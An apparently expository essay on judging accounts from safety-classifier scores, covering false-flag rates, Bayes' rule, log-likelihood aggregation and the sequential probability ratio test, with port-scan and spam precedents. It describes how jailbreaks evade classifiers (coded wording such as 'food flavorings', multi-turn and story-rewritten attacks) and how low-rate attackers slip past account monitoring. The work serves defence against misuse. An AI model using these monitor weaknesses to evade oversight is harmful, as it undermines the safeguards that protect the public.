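# Judging accounts from noisy safety-classifier scores: sequential tests, false alarms and slow attackers

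## Why one flagged request says little about an account

Companies that offer large language models to the public, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, forbid some uses, such as getting help with building biological weapons or breaking into other people's computers. They train their models to refuse such requests, but the training is imperfect, and people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. Providers therefore also run request classifiers, which are models that score each request, or each exchange of request and answer, by how likely it is to be misuse.

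An account, meaning one customer's login or programming key, may send a handful of requests a month or thousands a day. A safety classifier scores every request, and each score is weak evidence about whoever is behind the account. Sequential statistics, which deals with observations that arrive one after another, has rules for adding up such evidence and deciding when there is enough to act. A provider needs these rules because of how the classifiers work and how often they err.

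### From text to flag

The simplest classifiers read only the prompt. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added a second classifier that read the answer as the model produced it. The two classifiers worked separately, and attackers exploited that separation. In one jailbreak Anthropic describes, "food flavorings" is code for chemical reagents, so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which instead uses an exchange classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it.

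A classifier can also use a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. Running one takes very little extra computing, because the model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues run a probe on all traffic and pass the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier that reads the text. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two outputs.

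Whatever the classifier reads, it produces a score, and a score above a threshold chosen by the provider is a flag. A flag on actual misuse is a true flag, a flag on a benign request is a false flag, and misuse that scores below the threshold is a miss. At a given threshold, the catch rate is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

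The right balance between false flags and misses depends on how much harm each does. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Google DeepMind's probes by giving false flags on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses, because real attacks are very rare. They gave false flags on benign questions about computer security less than half the weight of misses. Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately set the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some flags therefore do not mean that the provider suspects anything. SC Media quoted an IBM security researcher who complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post.

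### Current error rates

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a "shadow deployment", meaning that it scored requests without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. That figure includes both true and false flags, so the false-flag rate can hardly be higher. Anthropic's system from a year earlier had refused 0.38% of queries.

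Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only one attack worked on more than five of the eight. This result is impressive, but it is not a catch rate, because it counts successful attack strategies rather than individual misses. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission against its biological weapons classifiers in all 24 combinations of question and classifier version, within 24 to 48 hours.

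*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe the researchers built for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. In November 2026 they tested it on 6,282 traces, which are recorded sessions in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. They split each trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the benign traces used for tuning, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test traces and flagged 5.44% of the benign test traces. Lowering that target to 1% reduced the catch rate to 65.0%.

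Those benign traces were hard cases, and the 5.44% averages four sources with very different rates. Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe, at the same looser setting, on real coding sessions and single questions about computer security, all benign and from outside the test set. The table gives all six rates.

| Benign material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Traces from the automated attack-testing campaign | 2.48% |
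| Single questions about computer security | 5.73% |
| Traces from deployment | 6.93% |
| Traces from the data vendor Handshake | 9.64% |
| Traces from the security company Gray Swan | 19.30% |

The last figure is imprecise (its standard error is over eight percentage points), but the spread is real and appears in other work too. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.71% of benign security questions and 11.48% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 8.58% of direct attack requests, 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. So a false-flag rate applies only to a particular combination of classifier, threshold and group of users. A provider that quotes a rate of 1% across all its traffic may have customers for whom the rate is 10%.

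Outsiders can check little of this. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared eleven commercial filters and general-purpose models on single prompts and found false-flag rates from zero to 18.9%, but they had no access to the monitors that large providers run in-house. The models they tested are also old by now. All the rates above are per query, per chunk or per trace, not per account.

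### Most flags can be innocent

Most flags can be wrong even when a classifier rarely flags benign requests. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are misuse, and the classifier flags 90% of misuse and 1% of benign requests. It then flags 900 misuse requests and 9,990 benign ones, so about 92% of its flags are on benign requests.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of requests that are misuse, t the catch rate and f the false-flag rate, then

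share of flags that are true = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When misuse is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the catch rate t would hardly help. Even with t at 100% in the example, 91% of flags would still be false. Lowering f does help, by an amount that depends on π. The table keeps the catch rate at 90%.

| Misuse among requests | False-flag rate | True flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Flags that are false |
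|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 85% |

The misuse shares here are assumptions, but for weapons questions the shadow deployment gives an upper limit. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged about 500 queries per million. If it catches 90% of such misuse, there were at most about 560 misuse queries per million, even if every flag was correct. The last row of the table comes to 590 flags per million, close to the observed rate, so most flags from a classifier as good as that one could still be wrong.

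### Two simple rules that fail

The most obvious policy, acting against any account that gets a flag, would mostly punish people for using the product a lot. If each benign request has an independent chance f of a false flag, an account that sends n benign requests gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1% and 500 requests, that probability is 99.3%, and the typical innocent account of that size has about five flags. Cutting f to 0.05% lowers the probability to 22%, which is still far too many customers to accuse, and for an account with 5,000 requests it rises back to 92%.

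Real flags are not independent. In the test by Alfano and colleagues, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign traces, and their figures imply about 13 chunks per trace. If flags were independent and all traces were the same length, roughly 10% of those traces would have had at least one flag, but only 5.44% did. Uneven lengths explain some of the difference, and bunching probably explains more, with a few benign traces drawing several flags each. Bunching reduces the number of innocent users who are flagged at all, but makes repeated false flags more likely for those whose use is unusual.

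The opposite policy is to let the classifier block requests but keep no record of its flags. This wastes evidence. Suppose an account has fifteen flags in 500 requests. A reviewer could explain away each one, but a benign account with independent flags at a 1% rate would average five, and would reach fifteen or more only about once in 5,000 times. Keeping no record also lets attackers retry without adding to any evidence against them, and jailbreaking takes many tries. The one serious success against the system of Cunningham and colleagues took 30 hours of work. Anthropic's stated goal in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement of Fable 5, is to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that the company can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, but slowing attackers down helps only if the defender counts flags over time.

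Banning an account after a fixed number of flags, such as three, does no better than the first rule, because a heavy user will eventually collect enough false flags to reach any limit. Dividing flags by requests accounts for heavy use, but the rate is unreliable for new accounts, where one false flag in the first five requests gives a flag rate of 20%.

### Answer, conversation, account

Much of the confusion goes away once one separates three decisions that all draw on the same scores.

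The provider must decide within moments whether to block an answer, and a mistake does little harm. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 at launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic could therefore set a wide safety margin, and reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. It could also revise the classifiers later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. A user whose habits stayed the same would have had a very different record of flags after that update.

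A conversation can be heading somewhere harmful even when no single message shows it, so judging a conversation is a different task from scoring its messages. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes on labels for either chunks or whole traces. The probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harmful chunks, while those trained on trace labels were slightly better at identifying harmful traces. In 795 of 2,828 harmful traces, the first flag came only after the first harmful chunk had passed, and another 168 were never flagged.

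Judging an account means considering everything a customer has sent, across conversations that may be unrelated. It can lead to a human review, restrictions on the account, or a ban. These harm an innocent customer far more than one blocked answer does, so they require stronger evidence. The judgment can also use facts that no request contains. For example, companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and the testers' requests look just like a criminal's. In describing its cybersecurity categories, Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the account is the natural place to record this information.

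Judging an account can also take longer than judging a single request. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists offline monitoring, which examines traffic after the fact, alongside real-time classifiers. With Fable 5, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its most capable models, partly to find attacks that "operate across many requests".

The provider can't judge an account just once, though, because an account has no last request at which to add up the evidence, and a customer who was harmless for a year may turn to misuse or lose the password to someone else. Waiting for a fixed number of requests lets a misusing account keep its access in the meantime, but checking after every request creates more chances to accuse an innocent customer. A monthly test that wrongly picks out 1% of benign accounts will pick out about 11% of them at least once over twelve months,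 if it uses a new batch of requests each time. The one-in-5,000 figure for fifteen flags likewise holds only if the provider checks once, at request 500. A rule for accounts has to stay reliable however often the provider checks. Preferably, it should also use the scores themselves, for instance as log-likelihood ratios, because a count of flags treats a score just over the threshold the same as one near the maximum.

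## Converting a classifier score into evidence about an account

A log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score favors one explanation over another. An account has two possible explanations, each with its own probability distribution of scores. The benign model, f₀, gives the probability of each score from a benign account, and the misuse model, f₁, gives its probability from a misusing account. The evidence in a score s is

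log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)].

With natural logarithms, a score that misusing accounts produce three times as often as benign accounts adds about 1.1, and one that benign accounts produce three times as often subtracts about 1.1. A score that both produce equally often adds zero.

Taking the logarithm lets us add up the evidence from each score. If an account's scores are independent given the kind of account, the probability of the whole series is the product of the individual probabilities. The likelihood ratio of the series is therefore the product of the individual ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Alan Turing added up evidence this way at Bletchley Park to work out the settings of German Enigma machines. But the scores aren't independent when false flags cluster, so ten false flags on the same repeated question amount to only one piece of evidence.

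The probability of misuse depends on both the sum and how common misusing accounts are. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) gives Bayes' rule in the form needed here: the log-odds after seeing the data equal the log-odds before plus the log-likelihood ratio. The log-odds of a probability p, or logit(p), are log [p / (1 − p)].

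### What a probability already contains

Most request classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability of misuse. The scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of misuse, so that 20% of requests scoring 0.2 are misuse. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers built from language models tend to be overconfident, so a provider will often have to calibrate the scores itself.

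Even a calibrated probability is not yet evidence, because it depends on how common misuse was in the data behind it. If a share q of the training requests was misuse, the classifier's p already includes the starting log-odds logit(q). Subtracting them leaves the evidence in the request:

logit(p) − logit(q).

The correction for the share of misuse in the training data can be large. If half the training requests were misuse, a score of 0.2 is evidence against misuse, with a log-likelihood ratio of −1.39. If only 1% were misuse, the same score is strong evidence for it, with a log-likelihood ratio of +3.21, which is a likelihood ratio of about 25.

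Training sets differ widely in their share of jailbreaks. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) was trained on conversations of which 49% were jailbreaks. For *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the share was about 20%. If each detector were calibrated on its own training data, a score of 0.3 from the first detector would be evidence against a jailbreak, while the same score from DeepContext would be evidence for one.

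Forensic scientists make this correction routinely. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) describes a system that uses phone data to judge, for example, whether the owner was driving or running. The system calibrates the classifier's score, converts it to odds, and divides by the odds in the training set. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) also covers a more direct method, fitting a distribution to each class's scores and taking the ratio of the two. A flag is either present or absent, so this method requires only the catch rate and the false-flag rate.

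The evidence stays valid when misuse becomes rarer or more common, as long as the scores within each group, misuse requests and benign requests, are distributed as before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) relies on the same assumption to adapt medical predictions to populations with different rates of disease. Noé and colleagues note that a calibrated log-likelihood ratio is its own log-likelihood ratio, which gives a provider a way to check the conversion. For example, an evidence value of 2 should be about 7.4 (e²) times as common among misuse requests as among benign ones.

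### Why raw scores do not add up

The sum of an account's raw scores mostly measures how much the account uses the product, because the scores are never negative. A benign account that sends 500 requests with an average score of 0.02 reaches 10, while an account that sends 20 requests, five scoring 0.95 and the rest 0.02, reaches only about 5.

The scale of a raw score is also arbitrary. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of a score leaves the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold unchanged. A provider could therefore square all its scores, adjust the threshold, and flag exactly the same requests. Squaring would change the sums, however. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but after squaring, the sums are 0.82 and 0.50. Calibration determines which scale to use, though it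 can't make a weak classifier better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which watches conversations for gradual jailbreaks, comes closer to adding evidence. It converts each risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds in benign conversations before adding the result to the total. Removing the accumulation raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but also raised the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8%. Subtracting the benign average instead of logit(q) matters over long histories, because it makes the average benign step zero. With a true log-likelihood ratio, the average benign step is negative, so an innocent account's total tends to fall.

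### The running example: an account that is 5% misuse

So far the evidence has been about single requests. Someone who misuses a model also asks it to fix code and write emails, so most of the account's requests may be ordinary. The misuse fraction, m, is the share of the account's requests that are misuse.

Take a classifier that flags 1% of benign requests and 60% of misuse requests, and a misusing account with a misuse fraction of 5%. These rates are assumptions. The misusing account's flag rate is

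0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.95%.

| | Benign account | Misusing account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request flagged | 1% | 3.95% | log (3.95 / 1) = +1.374 |
| Request not flagged | 99% | 96.05% | log (96.05 / 99) = −0.0303 |
| Average step per request | −0.0162 | +0.0252 | |

A flag adds 1.374 to the evidence of misuse and an unflagged request subtracts 0.0303, so one flag cancels out about 45 unflagged requests. The average step weights each of these amounts by how often it occurs. For the misusing account, the average step is 0.0395 × 1.374 − 0.9605 × 0.0303 = +0.0252.

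The account from earlier with fifteen flags in 500 requests has a total of 15 × 1.374 − 485 × 0.0303, or about 5.9, so a misusing account is about 380 times as likely as a benign one to produce this record. But if only one account in 1,000 is misusing the service, the starting log-odds are −6.9, and the probability that this account is misusing it is 27%. A typical benign account, with five flags in 500 requests, has a total of about −8.1.

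Applying the request-level ratio to a whole account gives badly wrong results, because it assumes that every request from a misusing account is misuse. Misuse requests are 60 times as likely as benign ones to draw a flag, so each flag would add log 60, or 4.09. Each unflagged request would subtract 0.91, since 60% of a pure misuser's requests would draw flags. The account with fifteen flags has a flag rate of only 3%, so it would score about −378, which would look like overwhelming proof of innocence. Adding 4.09 per flag and ignoring the unflagged requests produces the opposite error. The typical benign account would score 20.5, or odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of misuse.

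The same approach works with graded scores. If r is the likelihood ratio of a single request, the evidence about the account is

log (1 − m + m × r).

With r = 60 and m = 0.05, this gives log 3.95, as in the table. The request that scored 0.2 on a classifier trained with 1% misuse had a ratio of about 25, so it adds 0.78 to the account's total instead of 3.21. Even the most innocent-looking request subtracts at most 0.051, because misusing accounts also send many innocent-looking requests.

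This is a case of sparse-mixture detection, the general problem of detecting a few observations from one distribution among many from another. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies it to finding test questions that leaked into a model's training data. Accounts pose a further difficulty because the user, not the provider, sets m.

The steps also vary widely. For the misusing account, a single step has a standard deviation of 0.27, more than ten times its average, so it takes about 120 requests for the expected total to equal the total's standard deviation.

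### Maximum, count, average and decayed sum

Simpler rules, such as taking an account's maximum or average score, need none of these models and might be enough, but both have weaknesses. The maximum is good at catching one blatant request, but the highest of 500 benign scores will usually be higher than the highest of five, so heavy users look worse. The average can make heavy users look better, because many ordinary requests dilute a few harmful ones.

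Kramár and colleagues measured both effects within single prompts, where each score is for a token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a request. They trained the probes described below on short prompts and also tested them on very long ones. The benign long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
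|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over ten adjacent tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The probes also differ in other ways, and the five that summed maxima flagged between 1.85% and 82.14% of the long benign prompts. The researchers selected the probe in the last row. It looks for a short suspicious stretch, which suits an attack buried in a long document better than misuse scattered over months.

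The best rule also depends on the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared ways of combining the scores of an AI agent's steps to detect failed runs. The maximum score was best or tied for best on only three of 13 datasets, and the mean of the three largest scores did significantly better than the maximum on three datasets.

Counting flags is a reasonable method when the classifier outputs only flags, because the log-likelihood total is then a flag count with a correction for the number of requests. In the running example, the total after n requests and k flags is 1.404k − 0.0303n. A rule such as "ban after three flags" fails because it leaves out the second term.

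The average is harder to fix because it ignores the number of requests. One flag in 25 requests and 20 flags in 500 both give a flag rate of 4%. But in the running example, the misusing account is about twice as likely as a benign one to produce the first record, and over 400,000 times as likely to produce the second.

Weighting recent requests more heavily does not help, because a weighted average can never exceed the largest score. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a short proof. Let M be the largest score and give each score sᵢ a positive weight wᵢ. No score exceeds M, so the sum of wᵢsᵢ is at most M times the sum of the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives an average of at most M. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 and never reaches a threshold of 0.7, however many messages there are. Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten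 attacks, and five of them stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 even though every user message matched a suspicious pattern.

A decayed sum multiplies the old total by a number slightly below one before adding the new evidence. The effect of old false flags fades, and a long clean history no longer shields an account that turns to misuse. But decay also limits how far apart the average totals of misusing and benign accounts can move, however long the provider watches. With a factor of 0.99, the misusing account in the running example settles around 2.5, give or take 1.9, and a benign account settles around −1.6, give or take 1.0. Without decay, their average totals after 500 requests are 12.6 and −8.1.

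### Peak + accumulation

Corll's replacement for the average is a formula for firewalls that sit between an application and a language model and have to decide without running another model. Each user message gets a score from 0 to 1 according to which categories of suspicious phrasing it matches. The score for the conversation is

peak + 0.45 × (share of messages that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories beyond the first) + bonuses,

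with a maximum of 1. The peak is the highest message score. The bonuses are 0.2 for steadily rising scores and 0.7 for sending nearly the same message again and again. The firewall blocks at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now reach 0.95, while one message scoring 0.3 among four reaches only 0.41.

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 1.20% of the benign conversations. The false-positive rate is informative because nearly all the benign conversations were real ones with ChatGPT. The detection rate is less informative. Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of jailbreak prompts, so they contain the kind of phrasing that the patterns look for. On two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous language, the formula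 caught 0% of the attacks. Corll excluded these datasets from the headline result on the grounds that pattern matching can't detect such attacks.

There is also some doubt about the tuning. Corll reports using separate data to choose the weights and to run the final test, but the chart of the tuning results has the same counts, 588 and 10,066, as the final test. In that chart, raising the weight on the share of matching messages from 0.375 to 0.4 increases the catch rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of similar synthetic attacks crosses the threshold together. Real attacks would probably be less uniform.

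The formula doesn't accumulate much, despite its name, because the share of matching messages is an average. Four matches out of four count the same as 400 out of 400. That hardly matters in a short conversation, but it would for an account. After 500 requests, nearly every account in the running example has at least one flag, so the peak no longer separates them. The difference in flag rates, 3.95% against 1%, would then change the score by only 0.013.

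### Learned aggregators

One can train a model to combine the messages instead of writing a formula. Hu and colleagues use two networks. The first represents each message as a list of numbers. The second uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input, to compare messages with one another and look back at individual words. The model outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. When they replaced the second network with a plain average of the message representations, the catch rate fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

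DeepContext uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each message to the next. Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four general-purpose language models and safety classifiers, giving them either the whole conversation or just the last five messages. None did better with the whole conversation, and two did clearly worse. More history helps only if the detector can still pick out the harmful messages among the benign ones.

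The table compares these two with Corll's formula. Each was tested on different data, so the table does not rank them. The last column applies Bayes' rule to a setting where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack.

| Method | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Attacks in the test data | Flags that would be true at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 90.8% | 1.20% | 5.5% | 7% |
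| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 41.7% | 3% |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | 83% | about 3.5% | 20.8% | 2% |

The learned models have a great advantage over any sum of scores because they process the messages themselves. They can detect when several harmless-looking questions add up to a harmful request, which adding low scores cannot reveal. However, they are not ready to replace sums of scores for judging whole accounts. The model of Hu and colleagues processes at most the last 24 messages, and all three tests covered single conversations, not customers' histories.

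Attention can also lose information about how much evidence there is. Yu and Ha (2026) point out in *What Softmax Throws Away* that standard attention computes a weighted average, so repeating the same set of inputs leaves its output unchanged. It therefore has the same ceiling as other averages. Adding information about each message's position can restore some of the count. Yu and Ha instead change how attention normalizes its weights. This improved predictions of future links in networks in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but they did not test it on misuse.

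It is more practical to classify each conversation with a learned model and then add up the log-likelihood ratios across conversations. With the error rates of Hu and colleagues, a flag is about 33 times as likely on a jailbreak as on a benign conversation. If 5% of a misusing account's conversations are jailbreaks, each flagged conversation adds 0.95 to the account's total and each unflagged one subtracts 0.047. The misusing account's average step is about +0.026 per conversation, almost the same as the average step per request in the running example.

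## The sequential probability ratio test: deciding between a benign and a misusing account

The sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, is a rule for deciding when a running total of evidence is large enough to act on. Abraham Wald developed it for industrial quality control during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test adds up log-likelihood ratios, as the running example does, and stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The user chooses in advance the probability a of a false alarm on a benign account and the probability b of missing a misusing one.

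### Two boundaries and three outcomes

The total starts at zero. After each request, the provider adds that request's log-likelihood ratio to the total. If the total is then at or above the upper boundary, U, the provider raises an alarm. If it is at or below the lower boundary, L, the provider clears the account. Otherwise the provider waits for the next request.

To find U, consider every possible history that ends in an alarm. In each one the total is at least U, so a misusing account is at least e^U times as likely as a benign one to produce that history. The same must then hold for all these histories together. A misusing account sets off an alarm with probability 1 − b and a benign one with probability a, so 1 − b is at least e^U × a. The same argument for histories that end in clearance shows that b is at most e^L × (1 − a). Wald's approximation treats both inequalities as equalities:

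U = log [(1 − b) / a]

L = log [b / (1 − a)].

The argument covers histories of every length, so a is the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm. The provider can therefore check after every request without increasing that probability, which it could not do with the monthly test.

In the running example, a is 0.0001 and b is 0.1. The provider therefore accepts a false alarm on one benign account in 10,000 and a miss on one misusing account in ten. The boundaries are log 9,000 = 9.105 and log (0.1 / 0.9999) = −2.303.

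These values are approximate because the total usually overshoots the boundary it crosses. A flag can push the total up to 1.374 beyond the upper boundary, so the true probability of a false alarm is between one in 40,000 and one in 10,000. The downward steps are tiny, so the true probability of a miss is between 9.7% and 10%.

The table follows an invented account with ten flags in 160 requests. Each flag adds 1.374 and each unflagged request subtracts 0.0303.

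| Flagged request | Total just before | Total just after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.78 | −0.41 |
| 82 | −1.05 | 0.33 |
| 86 | 0.24 | 1.61 |
| 104 | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| 110 | 2.32 | 3.69 |
| 121 | 3.39 | 4.76 |
| 134 | 4.40 | 5.77 |
| 144 | 5.50 | 6.88 |
| 152 | 6.66 | 8.04 |
| 160 | 7.83 | 9.20 (alarm) |

The account nearly escaped detection. If request 60 had been misuse that the classifier missed, the total would have fallen below −2.303 at request 77, and the provider would have cleared the account five requests before the next flag.

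The test needs at least seven flags to raise an alarm, and seven are enough only if they all come within the first 23 requests. The account from earlier with fifteen flags in 500 requests has a total of 5.9, so the test would still be undecided about it unless the total had already reached a boundary.

### How long a decision takes

The expected length of the test follows from a result called Wald's identity: the expected total at the end equals the average step times the expected number of requests. A misusing account ends near U with probability 1 − b and near L with probability b. A benign account ends near U with probability a and near L with probability 1 − a. Dividing by the average steps from the running example gives

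misusing account: [(1 − b)U + bL] / 0.0252 ≈ 316 requests

benign account: [aU + (1 − a)L] / (−0.0162) ≈ 142 requests.

The jump past the upper boundary adds up to about 50 requests to the first figure. After 316 requests, the misusing account has sent about 16 that are actual misuse.

Stricter error rates require fairly few extra requests. Cutting a to one in 100,000 raises the upper boundary by 2.3 and raises the average number of requests needed to reach a decision on a misusing account from 316 to about 398. Each tenfold cut in a adds about the same number of requests, however small a already is.

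A test with a fixed number of requests would need about 570 to reach the same error rates. The SPRT needs a little over half as many for misusing accounts and a quarter as many for benign ones. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives an average reduction in sample size of 50% or more in many cases.

### What the optimality theorem proves

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the SPRT has the lowest possible expected number of observations under both the benign model and the misuse model, among all tests of these two hypotheses whose false-alarm and miss probabilities are no higher than its own. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, calls this result "unexpectedly strong", because one might have thought that a test could decide faster on one kind of account by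 deciding more slowly on the other.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. It also covers only the two hypotheses in the test, which in the running example are flag rates of exactly 1% and exactly 3.95%. An account with a flag rate of about 2.15% has an average step of zero, so its total moves up and down with no overall trend until it hits a boundary. This takes about 500 requests on average, and roughly a fifth of such accounts set off an alarm. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that, for some tests, the expected number of observations when the true value lies between the two hypotheses is greater than the number used by the equivalent fixed-length test.

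Gary Lorden designed a variant, the 2-SPRT, for these in-between cases. It runs two tests at once, each comparing an intermediate rate with one of the original two. It stops as soon as one test rules out its original rate, and decides in favor of the other original rate. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares the methods for rates of 0.3 and 0.5, with both error probabilities at 5%. The 2-SPRT needs at most 45.2 observations on average, whatever the true rate, while an SPRT with the same error probabilities needs up to 50.8. The gain is modest, and the SPRT is simpler to run.

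### Port scanners and spam senders

Network security researchers have used the SPRT to turn unreliable verdicts on single events into judgments about where the events came from.

In a port scan, a remote machine looks for vulnerable servers by trying to connect to one address after another at a site. Scanners often try addresses where nothing answers, while ordinary visitors usually know which addresses they want. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) therefore applies an SPRT to whether each machine's first connection to each new address succeeds or fails. The paper tests this method on one day of logs from each of two research laboratories.

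The test caught all 129 machines that the laboratories' own monitoring software, Bro, had reported as scanners. It flagged a scanner after it had tried about four addresses, while Bro waited for 20. The test raised no false alarms on the 96 benign machines at the smaller laboratory. At the larger one, it raised false alarms on 33 of 2,811 benign machines, or 1.2%, against a target of 1%. Of those 33, 29 were web crawlers, which visit many addresses to index them, or proxies, which relay other people's traffic. These machines were harmless but unusual, much like the penetration testers among a model's customers.

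These error rates probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Jung and colleagues had no independent labels for most of the machines, so they sorted them into benign and suspect by the share of connections that failed, which is also what the test measures. They acknowledge that their argument is "nearly circular".

Spam detection is a closer parallel, because its verdicts come from an imperfect classifier. In *Detecting Spam Zombies by Monitoring Outgoing Messages*, Duan, Chen and colleagues looked for computers on the Florida State University network that criminals had taken over to send spam. Their system, SPOT, applied an SPRT to a spam filter's verdicts on each computer's messages. In two months of email from 440 internal addresses, it identified 132 as compromised. The researchers confirmed 110 of these because the computers had sent a known virus or worm, and 16 more mainly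 because over 98% of their messages were spam.

SPOT missed seven compromised addresses, or 5.3% of the known ones, against a target of 1%. If the six unconfirmed alarms were all false, the false-alarm rate was about 2%, also against a target of 1%. The real miss rate may be higher, because the researchers could count a miss only if the address had sent a virus or worm. They suggest that the test did worse than its targets partly because spam goes out in batches from a shared template, so the verdicts are not independent. False flags also tend to bunch, so a provider that sets the false-alarm target, a, to one in 10,000 may get a higher rate.

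SPOT still did far better than two simpler rules on the same data. A limit of 30 spam messages an hour missed 53 compromised addresses, and a rule based on the percentage of spam missed 51. But the researchers chose the thresholds for these rules themselves, and other values might have done better.

SPOT was also fast, needing only three messages to detect over 80% of the compromised machines, according to Duan and colleagues. The count should probably be four, since three spam verdicts add up to 4.51 at their settings, short of the upper boundary of 4.60. Either count is far fewer than the 316 requests in the running example. The table shows where the difference comes from, with all expected numbers of events calculated from Wald's formula.

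| | Port scans | Spam | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious event | Failed connection | Spam verdict | Flag |
| Assumed rate, benign source | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Assumed rate, bad source | 80% | 90% | 3.95% |
| Evidence from a suspicious event | +1.386 | +1.504 | +1.374 |
| Evidence from an ordinary event | −1.386 | −2.079 | −0.030 |
| Average step, bad source | +0.832 | +1.146 | +0.025 |
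| Target false-alarm probability | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Target miss probability | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected events to decide on a bad source | 5.4 | 3.9 | 316 |

A flag adds almost as much evidence as a failed connection. But most of a scanner's connections fail, while the misusing account draws a flag only once in about 25 requests, so evidence against it builds up about 33 times more slowly. The stricter false-alarm target matters much less, because even if it were relaxed to 1%, the test would still need about 150 requests on average. The two precedents therefore show that the method works on real traffic when bad sources misbehave most of the time, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when 95% of a bad source's activity is ordinary.

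### Clearing an account for good

The SPRT assumes that an account is either benign or misusing from its first request to its last. The test ends once the total reaches the lower boundary. Jung and colleagues also ignored a machine after reaching a decision about it, which is reasonable with a single day of logs, but a customer may keep an account for years.

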